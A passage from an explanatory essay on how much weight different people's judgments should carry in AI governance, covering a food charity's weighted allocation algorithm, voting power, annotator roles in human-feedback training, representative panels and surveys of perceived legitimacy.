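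| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half with the fewest donations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without making drives longer. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

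These results show little about how the weights affected the outcome, because the study did not report what the same 23 models would have chosen with equal votes. The difference might have been small. Distance was among the top three factors in every group's average model, and organisations in greater need scored higher in all of them. Staff cared more than the others about travel time and about how long an organisation had waited, so their extra weight probably made both factors count for more in the algorithm's choices. The results also come from a simulation, which cannot show whether drivers would have accepted the trips. Lee and colleagues planned a field trial, but Procaccia's 2026 lecture still presents the results on historical data.

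### Weight is not voting power

A group with 24% of the votes does not necessarily have twice as much influence as a group with 12%. Suppose the four groups at the food charity held a yes/no vote, each voted as a bloc, and a proposal needed more than half the total weight. Staff, with 46%, would win with any one ally. The other three groups could beat staff only by voting together, with 54%.

The Banzhaf index measures a group's voting power by counting how often it can change the result. For each group, there are eight ways the other three can vote. Staff decide the result in six of them, all except the two where the other groups agree. Donors decide it in only two, when recipients and volunteers vote together against staff. Recipients and volunteers also decide it in two cases each. The four counts add up to 12, so the normalised shares are 6/12, or 50%, for staff and 2/12, or 16.7%, for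 each of the other groups. Donors therefore have the same voting power as recipients, although they have less than half the weight.

Small changes in weight can have large effects on power. If eight percentage points moved from donors to recipients, donors would have 3% and could never change the result, because staff and donors together would have only 49%, while recipients and volunteers could win with 51%. Staff, recipients and volunteers would each have a third of the power. Staff would still have 46% of the weight, but if they had 51%, they would have all the power.

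The study did not count votes this way. Each person's model voted separately, so members of a group could disagree, and the models ranked many organisations instead of answering yes or no. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) shows how much the number of options matters, using an example in which three groups have 6, 5 and 3 votes. With two options, any two groups can outvote the third, so all three have equal power. With three options and a Borda count, their power is 0.68, 0.60 and 0.36, where 1 is the power of a group that decides alone. Power follows weight more closely with three options than with two, so donors at the food charity probably had less power than recipients in the real count. These figures assume that every ranking is equally likely and that the groups rank independently, which is unrealistic when everyone favours needy organisations nearby.

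The Borda count can also give a large group more power than a yes/no vote would. Suppose the groups vote as blocs on organisations A, B and C. Staff, with 46% of the weight, rank them A, B, C, and everyone else ranks them B, A, C. B wins by 154 points to 146. If staff pretend to like B least, A still has 146 points but B falls to 108, so A wins even though groups with 54% of the weight prefer B. Lee and colleagues think participants would find this hard to exploit, because each person's model votes on many future donations that nobody can predict. That is plausible for a volunteer, but less so for staff who see every donation and know the recipients well.

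### Who votes on the weights?

Asking participants to set the weights leaves open how much each participant's answer should count. Lee and colleagues averaged the answers, so each participant had an equal say in setting the weights, although the weights themselves were unequal. About two thirds of those asked were volunteers or came from recipient organisations, so together these groups had most of the influence over the average.

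Suppose volunteers and recipients wanted staff to have 40% of the votes, while staff and donors wanted staff to have 58%. Averaging the answers with each person counted equally gives staff 46%. Counting each of the four groups equally gives them 49%. Using the weights in the table gives them just over 50%, enough to win every yes/no vote alone.

One possible solution is to repeat the last step until the weights stop changing. Suppose staff propose 70% for themselves and everyone else proposes 40% for staff. Whatever the starting weights, the process settles where w = 0.7w + 0.4(1 − w), which gives staff about 57%. This resembles the earlier method in which experts rate each other. But it rewards selfishness. If staff propose 100% for themselves, they end up with all the voting weight. A developer can't count on stakeholders being as modest as the donors in the food study when more is at stake.

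The regress matters less when people nearly agree. Only one participant favoured equal weights, so a majority vote among the participants would have rejected equality under any starting weights that gave that person less than half the votes. The decision to use unequal weights therefore depended much less on the starting weights than the exact figure of 46% did.

The economists Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a constitution self-stable if a society using it would not vote to change it. An earlier version of their paper applies the idea to rules that differ in the majority needed for change, and finds that in some situations none is self-stable.

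*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* describes a related inconsistency, in which a rule used to choose among rules does not choose itself. An example from *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2021) can illustrate it. Four groups are choosing a club leader.

| Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bob | Clara | Ann |
| 4 | Ann | Clara | Bob |
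| 3 | Ann | Bob | Clara |
| 1 | Bob | Clara | Ann |

If only first choices count, Ann beats Bob by 7 votes to 6. Under a Borda count, Bob beats Ann by 15 points to 14. Suppose the groups must first choose between these two rules, knowing who would win under each. Groups with seven votes in total prefer Ann, so they also prefer the first-choice rule. With only two options, a Borda count is the same as a weighted majority vote, so it would select the first-choice rule over itself.

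If the ballot also includes a third rule that would elect Clara, the Borda count does select itself, again by 15 points to 14. Whoever decides which rules are on the ballot can therefore decide the outcome. A developer can't solve the problem by looking for a rule that always selects itself, either. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) cites a result by Koray that dictatorship is the only such rule that also treats the alternatives alike and respects unanimous choices when there are at least three alternatives.

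### Would a council do better?

Bachmann and colleagues propose that a deliberative council set the weights, to stop developers from using technical arguments to override the public. They have not designed or tried such a council, and they leave open how to identify the stakeholders and assess their relative importance.

Suppose 412 Food Rescue had asked a council of 15 randomly chosen Pittsburgh residents to set its weights. This would have improved on asking only the people already involved, because most of the residents would have had no group of their own to favour, and they could have asked why the people who ate the food had no votes. But the council would have needed advice, and the people who knew the operation best were the staff, whose own weight was the largest in dispute. It would therefore have had to hear from clients and outside experts as well.

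It would also need a way to combine its members' proposals. If it averages them, members can shift the result by exaggerating. For example, if 15 members all propose 46% for staff and two of them switch to 100%, the average rises to 53%, a majority. For setting numerical thresholds, Bachmann and colleagues recommend procedures based on the median, which a few extreme answers barely affect. But median weights may not add up to 100%. If three members divide the votes among three groups as 50–30–20, 30–50–20 and 20–30–50, the medians are 30, 30 and 20, which total only 80%. Someone then has to rescale them, which can again give members a reason to exaggerate.

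Setting the weights could take a lot of work. Bachmann and colleagues describe eight stages of AI development and use at which the public could have a say, from authorising a system to adjusting its behaviour after release. If each stage had its own weights, four groups would need 32 weights. A large AI company could manage this, but a small charity probably could not. Experts could help by calculating how much voting power each group would have under each proposal, since a council might not realise that giving donors 3% of the weight could leave them with no power.

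A council that sets the voting weights needs a voting rule too, so the question of how to weight people comes up again. If each member has one vote, the council weights its own members equally when deciding whether others should count unequally. That is a reasonable place to stop, because anyone who wants more weight for their own group has to persuade people who mostly do not belong to it.

### Later systems

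Later AI systems in which participants set each other's weights are hard to find. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, comes fairly close. Seven groups, including affected communities, technical experts and industry representatives, each propose how much weight to give different risks. But a formula determines how much each group's proposal counts, based on scores for expertise, impact and other factors. Each group's weight is proportional to eᵘ, where u is its total score, so small differences in score change the weights a lot. If all seven groups have the same score, each has a weight of 14%. Raising one group's score by one point increases its weight to 31%.

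*Lark* (2025), a system of AI agents that serves several stakeholders, combines their rankings with a weighted Borda count like the food charity's. The paper describes this count as robust to strategic manipulation, but in the earlier example, staff won by ranking their main rival last.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026), stakeholder groups say how much each measure of an AI system's performance should matter. The framework averages their answers, using group weights that can reflect population size or institutional priority. Here, a group's influence matches its weight. If a group with 11% of the weight raises its answer by ten points, the average rises by 1.1 points, whatever the other groups say. A developer who wants this could therefore ask for numbers and average them, although people can still exaggerate.

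Another approach is to rank stakeholders by fixed criteria instead of asking them to rank each other. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) proposes judging each stakeholder's place in a decision by harm, urgency, legitimacy and power. The people who ate the charity's food would rank high on harm and urgency, since a bad allocation could leave them hungry and they could not wait long for a better one. Power is a more doubtful criterion, because it gives more say to groups that already have influence.

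## What does each weighting cost in legitimacy?

A decision is legitimate if the people bound by it have good reason to accept how it was made. Perceived legitimacy is whether they do accept it, which researchers can measure with surveys. The food charity could easily justify its weights to the donors who gave an opinion, because they agreed that donors should have the least say. Most people affected by an AI system never help decide how much each person's judgment counts, and they may ask why someone else's counted for more than theirs.

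Whether people accept a set of rules can differ from whether they have good reason to. If a company held a public vote on its chatbot's rules and secretly ignored the result, users might accept the rules without good reason. A panel chosen by a fair lottery might write rules that the public rejects because few people have heard of the panel.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance does not secure public acceptance. Social media gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should decide whose speech gets seen. AI developers could face a similar question even if they make their models more accurate or more helpful.

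### Three roles for annotators

How much legitimacy a weighting loses depends partly on the contributors' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to cases its staff have no time to rate. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, in which case their decision gives the developer a reason to act whether or not it is correct.

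Coyne doubts that a single annotator could have authority over anyone, but he thinks a group might if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to respect their decisions. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and notes that governments also create independent agencies and let them make their own decisions.

| Role | Whom to select | How to combine conflicting judgments | When the developer may overrule them |
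|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would | Usually take the majority and treat disagreement as noise | Whenever it disagrees |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Usually take the majority | When it has better evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the share on each side | When it has better evidence of those views |
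| Authority | A random or representative group | Choose a fair rule, perhaps majority rule | Not simply because it disagrees |

In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, annotators were meant to stand in for the researchers, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them, with a flexible cut-off of 75%. This screen suits that role, but it would defeat the purpose of a panel meant to represent the public.

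Suppose a screening test has 20 questions, 12 easy and eight contested. On the contested questions, 40% of applicants share the researchers' views and 60% take the opposite view. The first group agrees with the researchers on all 20 questions and passes. The second group agrees only on the 12 easy questions and fails. The remaining applicants all have an equal vote, but they unanimously support views that most applicants rejected.

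Coyne thinks Anthropic's 2022 feedback project mostly treated crowdworkers as sources of evidence, because it did not select them for agreeing with Anthropic's staff, although its Slack channel made their judgments less independent. He classifies jury learning as an exercise of authority because it concerns which groups should decide. This seems generous by his own conditions, since the developer chooses the jury's composition, which need not match the population, and the jurors are simulations of people who never saw the comment being judged.

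### Matching roles to tasks

Because no single role suits every question, Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate tasks, each with its own recruitment, instructions and method of counting. For example, there is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and the company has a property right in its product. Annotators could therefore extend the company's judgment on style, and perhaps also provide evidence of what customers like.

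Whether it is offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs depends on a community's standards, so annotators should provide evidence about those standards. They should also provide evidence on factual questions, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Coyne reserves authority for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The question of who won has a factual answer, but he thinks a decision to refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

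The election example is the least convincing, because a representative panel could vote to have the chatbot withhold a true answer. A developer could instead rely on evidence about who won and ask the panel only how to discuss the result with people who dispute it. Separating facts from values in this way would also help with psychiatrists' ratings.

Under this scheme, expert weights suit factual questions and census weights suit questions about community standards. It gives less guidance on how to weight people with more at stake. Coyne allows that group membership may justify extra weight when annotators provide evidence or exercise authority, but he does not say how much. When tasks conflict, a developer also has to decide how much each should count, and Coyne suggests asking which of the three roles fits that decision too.

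### Claiming public authority while keeping control

Developers can also say annotators have one role while using them in another, which Coyne calls misattribution. A developer that says its annotators represent the public can use that claim to defend itself if the chatbot causes harm. But if it chose annotators who agreed with it and corrected those who didn't, it kept control while appearing to pass on some of the responsibility. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use for hiding one's responsibility behind a technology.

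OpenAI and Anthropic both recruited broadly for their public-input exercises, but neither agreed to be bound by the results. The participants therefore gave advice and had no authority in Coyne's sense. Both companies published what they did with the advice, so the charge of misattribution would apply only if somebody presented the resulting rules as the public's decision.

Abiri's broader objection applies even to a company that describes its process honestly. Companies can imitate public institutions by writing formal rules, hearing appeals and publishing reasoned rulings, as Meta does through its Oversight Board. This can make decisions less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify the company's power to make them. Abiri wants rules to come from institutions that the public already recognises, with reasons that ordinary people can follow and a real opportunity to challenge decisions. If he is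 right, no choice of annotator weights can by itself make a company's rules acceptable to the public.

### More votes for the competent

In the best-known proposal for unequal votes, *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one and five or six for a lawyer or physician. If voters were independent and optimally weighted, and an unskilled labourer picked the better option 60% of the time, someone would have to pick it 92% of the time to merit six votes to the labourer's one. Mill had no measurements of how often people chose correctly, so he used occupation as a rough sign of competence.

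He also thought that people with extra votes should never be able to outvote everyone else combined. If professionals have six votes each and everyone else has one, professionals can outvote the rest when they make up more than a seventh of the voters.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not entitle anyone to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what a patient should eat without having the right to enforce that diet. Estlund holds that political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. He adds that educated voters may share biases that nobody has identified, which could cancel the benefit of their knowledge.

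Jason Brennan replies in *Against Democracy* (2016) that every vote is an exercise of power over other people. A defendant can reasonably object to a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens can object to an incompetent electorate for the same reason. His argument requires only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that experts have a special right to rule.

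To deal with hidden biases, Brennan suggests letting everyone vote while recording their demographic traits and testing their political knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate how a population with the same demographics would have voted if it had been well informed. This combines expert weights with something like post-stratification. It can correct for well-informed voters being richer or older than the public, but not for other ways they differ from less informed people of the same age and income.

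Brennan's argument also needs a test of competence, which developers lack for contested moral questions. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) call the result a "justificatory gap" in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. If a developer could prove that a rule was right, the proof would justify imposing it. Without that proof, the developer needs another justification, and a vote among those affected is one candidate.

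Supporters of democracy cannot easily fill this gap with Condorcet's theorem. Steingrüber and Baum note that supporters of expert rule could apply the same theorem to a large group of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, whereas part of the case for a vote is that nobody can be sure there is one.

Giving experts more weight therefore reduces legitimacy only slightly when they are judging facts. A pharmacist who marks a dose as wrong gives the developer a reason to believe it is wrong, and nobody has to accept the pharmacist's authority over them. The reduction is larger when experts' ratings also reflect their values. Estlund's objection applies if a few psychiatrists' tolerance for risk determines how a chatbot treats millions of people who might reasonably choose differently.

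### More votes for those affected

Giving people more weight when they have more at stake can look like another way of ranking citizens. A person with one vote may feel that a neighbour with five has a higher status, whatever the reason for the difference.

Defenders can reply that these weights are set for each decision rather than fixed for each person. In the earlier example with three proposals, everyone's weights added up to 7, so nobody had a higher rank overall. Totals will not always be equal, since an AI system may affect some people in almost everything it does. But those people are also more exposed to the system, which makes their extra weight harder to see as a privilege.

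The objection is harder to answer when people get extra weight because they belong to a group, such as the targets of harmful content. The extra weight can look permanent and may mark the whole group as vulnerable. Developers can reduce this loss of legitimacy by applying the extra weight only to content about that group and explaining why.

A more practical problem is that somebody must certify how badly a decision would hurt people, and that is often the developer, which may prefer a particular result. In the earlier example of ten people and one chatbot setting, a developer that put the three opponents' losses at 2 each instead of 5 would get the permissive setting adopted, and the three might never learn why they had lost.

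People may also find it hard to prove a harm to those who haven't experienced it. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) discusses people of colour who describe microaggressions (small everyday slights) and then have to show that each one was not a misunderstanding, which is nearly impossible. An institution can therefore invite them to speak and still be unable to recognise the harm they describe.

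Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1990), who argued that oppressed groups need explicit representation because a dominant group's outlook can pass for a neutral one. Organisers can use her five forms of oppression, which include marginalisation and violence, as a public standard for choosing groups. Someone still has to apply the standard, so people who disagree with the result need a way to challenge it. Abiri's conditions for a credible appeal would suit this purpose. They include easy access, an impartial reviewer and the power to correct mistakes.

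### Deferring to a panel

Representative panels seem to avoid ranking anyone, because each member has one vote and stands in for many similar people. Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that they weaken legitimacy in a different way, because people outside the panel would have to accept its decisions blindly.

Suppose a panel of 40 mirrors the public, and 16 members support a proposed rule at the start. After hearing experts and talking to each other, ten of the 24 opponents change their minds, and the rule passes by 26 to 14. Most of the public still opposes it, so the discussion that improved the members' judgment also made their views less like the public's. An opponent outside the panel hears that people like them considered the rule carefully and approved it, but cannot know whether they would have been one of the ten who changed their minds.

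In *Against Elections* (2014), Alexander Guerrero defends random selection by comparing it with elections. He argues that most voters know too little to monitor elected politicians, so powerful interests can influence those politicians more easily. Randomly chosen citizens would have time to study one subject and would owe nothing to donors. A similar comparison helps the case for panels in AI, where the public usually has to defer to a company's staff, whom it did not choose and whose discussions it cannot hear.

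In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore argues for lotteries because they give everyone an equal chance of serving. She would also let citizens outside the panel propose laws and call for referendums, so they would not have to defer blindly to it. The equal-chance argument is weaker for panels of volunteers, because people who always decline have no chance of serving.

Estlund's comparison with juries offers another defence. As Coyne describes it, people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are randomly selected. The comparison supports using panels to decide questions such as whether a post broke an existing rule. It gives less support to panels that write new rules on contested values, since nobody can check whether those panels tend to be right.

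Lafont would keep panels to inform and challenge public debate but would not give them the final decision. A panel can also reduce the need for blind deference by publishing its reasons, including those of the 14 who voted against the rule. Outsiders could then judge the arguments, though some would still disagree.

### Losing every vote

Equal votes do not require anyone to certify who is an expert or who is harmed, but they can leave the same people on the losing side every time. Suppose a group decides ten questions, each by 60% to 40%. If the losing 40% is chosen at random each time, any one person has only about a one-in-10,000 chance of losing all ten, but if the same 40% always votes together, everyone in it loses all ten.

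Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule because they can expect to win on other issues, and a permanent minority cannot expect this. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), Arash Abizadeh argues that equal votes do not give a persistent minority equal power, and that limiting the majority may therefore serve equality. Wielinga and Buijsman doubt that majority voting alone can ensure that anyone takes a minority's concerns seriously.

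Training on human feedback can make this problem worse, because a developer who keeps only the majority's choice in each comparison may overrule the same minority thousands of times. Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for the failure to consider a minority's preferences when ethics requires it. He attributes it partly to developers who want to know what the population prefers but treat disagreement as noise.

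Defenders of equal weights can reply that permanent minorities are less common in annotation than the ten-vote example suggests. Most of the variation Saakyan and colleagues found was within demographic groups, so these groups rarely vote as blocs. But a minority united by religion or politics may vote more consistently, and census categories could miss it.

Where a permanent minority does exist, developers can protect it without giving its members extra votes. They can let users choose their own settings on matters that affect only themselves, or rule out certain harms before anyone votes. They could also draw one ballot at random for each question and follow it. Over ten questions, a 40% minority would win four on average and lose all ten only 0.6% of the time. Like the proportional method described earlier, random ballots suit matters of taste better than safety rules.

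### What people accept

The objections so far concern whether people have good reason to accept a decision. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) studied what people do accept in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They showed US Facebook users decisions about whether to remove a post. To select the posts, they asked 56 people whether each of 58 real posts about subjects such as racism, vaccination and electoral fraud should stay up, and chose nine that divided opinion.

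Each participant in the main experiment saw four decisions, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users respectively. The researchers actually chose each outcome at random and revealed this only at the end. Participants rated their satisfaction with the outcome, their trust in the process, whether the process could be fair, whether Facebook should keep using it and whether it should have authority over such decisions. The researchers added the five ratings into a score from 5 to 25 and analysed the responses of the 93 people who passed their attention checks.

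Expert panels scored 1.68 points higher than juries and 1.81 points higher than algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to do best because of their democratic character. The experts' lead of 1.02 points over contractors was not statistically significant. When participants compared the processes directly, 41% named experts as the most trustworthy and 28% named juries. About half (51%) considered algorithms the most impartial. In their written answers, 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views.

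Agreement with the outcome mattered much more than who made the decision. Participants who fully agreed gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who fully disagreed, which is four times the largest gap between processes. Pan and colleagues found no sign that people minded an unwelcome decision less when experts made it, although 93 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect. The researchers deliberately chose divisive posts, so agreement may matter less for routine decisions.

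*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 3,000 US adults, surveyed in 2023. Participants rated 20 hypothetical panels that decided whether online content was "harmfully misleading", imagining that they disagreed with each decision. The table shows estimated ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who decides | Rating |
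|---|---|
| Three experts on the subject, with discussion | 4.33 |
| 30 laypeople from a representative pool, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| Three laypeople from a politically balanced group | 3.61 |
| Three laypeople from a representative pool | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| An algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
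| A coin flip | 2.78 |

The head of the company was rated no more legitimate than a coin flip. Lay panels were rated much higher when they were larger, when their members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and usually when members could talk to each other. Increasing a panel from three people to 30 raised its rating, but increasing it to 3,000 did not raise it further.

Republicans rated the best lay panels above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the reverse and independents rated them about equally. Republicans also rated most kinds of lay panel higher when members had to pass a test. Martel and colleagues suggest that Republicans' doubts are about who the experts are, not whether expertise is useful. Giving experts more weight may therefore increase acceptance among some people more than others, even when everyone values knowledge.

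The knowledge test brings back part of Mill's idea, even though everyone on the panel has one vote. If graduates pass more often than others, a panel drawn from a representative pool will no longer be representative unless organisers set quotas among those who pass. The experiment also concerned misleading content, where facts matter a great deal. Americans who prefer experts for that task might not want them to decide how a chatbot should discuss religion.

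Procedure mattered more in other research than in Pan and colleagues' study. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a separate 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. People may have valued having a say, or they may have tried alternatives and found none better.

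### Whom Americans want in charge

Surveys about AI usually ask which institution should be in charge, rather than how to weight people's judgments. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that the research organisation RAND conducted in March and April 2025. In it, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at least 6 out of 10, and 48% rated it 10.

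Respondents agreed less about whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked an institution, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Sargent and colleagues take this as support for shared control, but acknowledge that many Americans have not yet formed a clear preference.

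When government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% of Americans think the government should generally have the final say and 16% would leave it to the companies, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. The average across countries was 54%. These results are compatible if many Americans distrust the government but distrust AI companies more.

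Americans also want experts to have a role. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 72% of US adults wanted independent experts to run AI safety tests. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a modest preference for focusing policy debates on science (57%) rather than the public's values (42%). This suggests that Americans want both kinds of input.

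None of these questions covered whether a representative panel should decide how a chatbot behaves, or whether some people's votes should count for more. The content moderation experiments come closer, but they concern individual posts, not the rules that shape a model's answers to everyone.

### The case against democratising AI

Some critics think that AI developers should not try to involve more people. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to broader and deeper public participation in AI governance. He argues that it answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and uses so many resources that it creates injustices. He also argues that it overlooks some moral problems while creating others, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it.

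Whether an AI system needs legitimacy depends partly on how much power it has over people. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for public control is that it prevents illegitimate coercion. This argument works only if a system's values can coerce its users, the coercion is illegitimate, and a vote could justify it in a way that expert decisions could not. The argument is weak for a chatbot's tone, because someone who dislikes it can switch to another chatbot. It is stronger when an employer's AI system screens job applicants, or when one company controls the only capable model.

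Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against AI monopolies and a mix of expert and public judgment. In one version, the public would identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add others or veto some. The veto would need limits, or experts could use it to remove any consideration they disagreed with.

On duplication, Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. A law might require AI-generated text to carry a watermark, but that would not mean voters had approved replacing translators with AI. They also point out that a legislature may have neglected the people a system affects most. Himmelreich could answer that voters should then demand a better law, which would bind every company, not only those that choose to consult the public.

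The objection about resources is harder to dismiss. Participation takes time and money, which the people most at risk often lack, so those with more of both may gain further influence. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and concentrating on decisions about how to govern a system, which take less work than helping to design it. They also suggest that decision-makers find other ways to learn about the needs of people who still cannot take part effectively. Payment helps with the cost of attending but would not help someone who is too ill to take part.

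Wielinga and Buijsman think giving oppressed groups an effective voice is likely to reduce problems such as discriminatory hiring software, though they concede that there may be better ways to prevent discrimination. Their main argument doesn't depend on results, because they think listening to people is part of treating them as equals. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues also defend participation in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025). They consider eight common sceptical arguments to be misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

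Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, instead of asking more people to take part in more decisions. A more democratic regulator could still convene a representative panel or consult the people a system might harm. Unlike a company, it would have a public mandate to decide how much their judgments should count.
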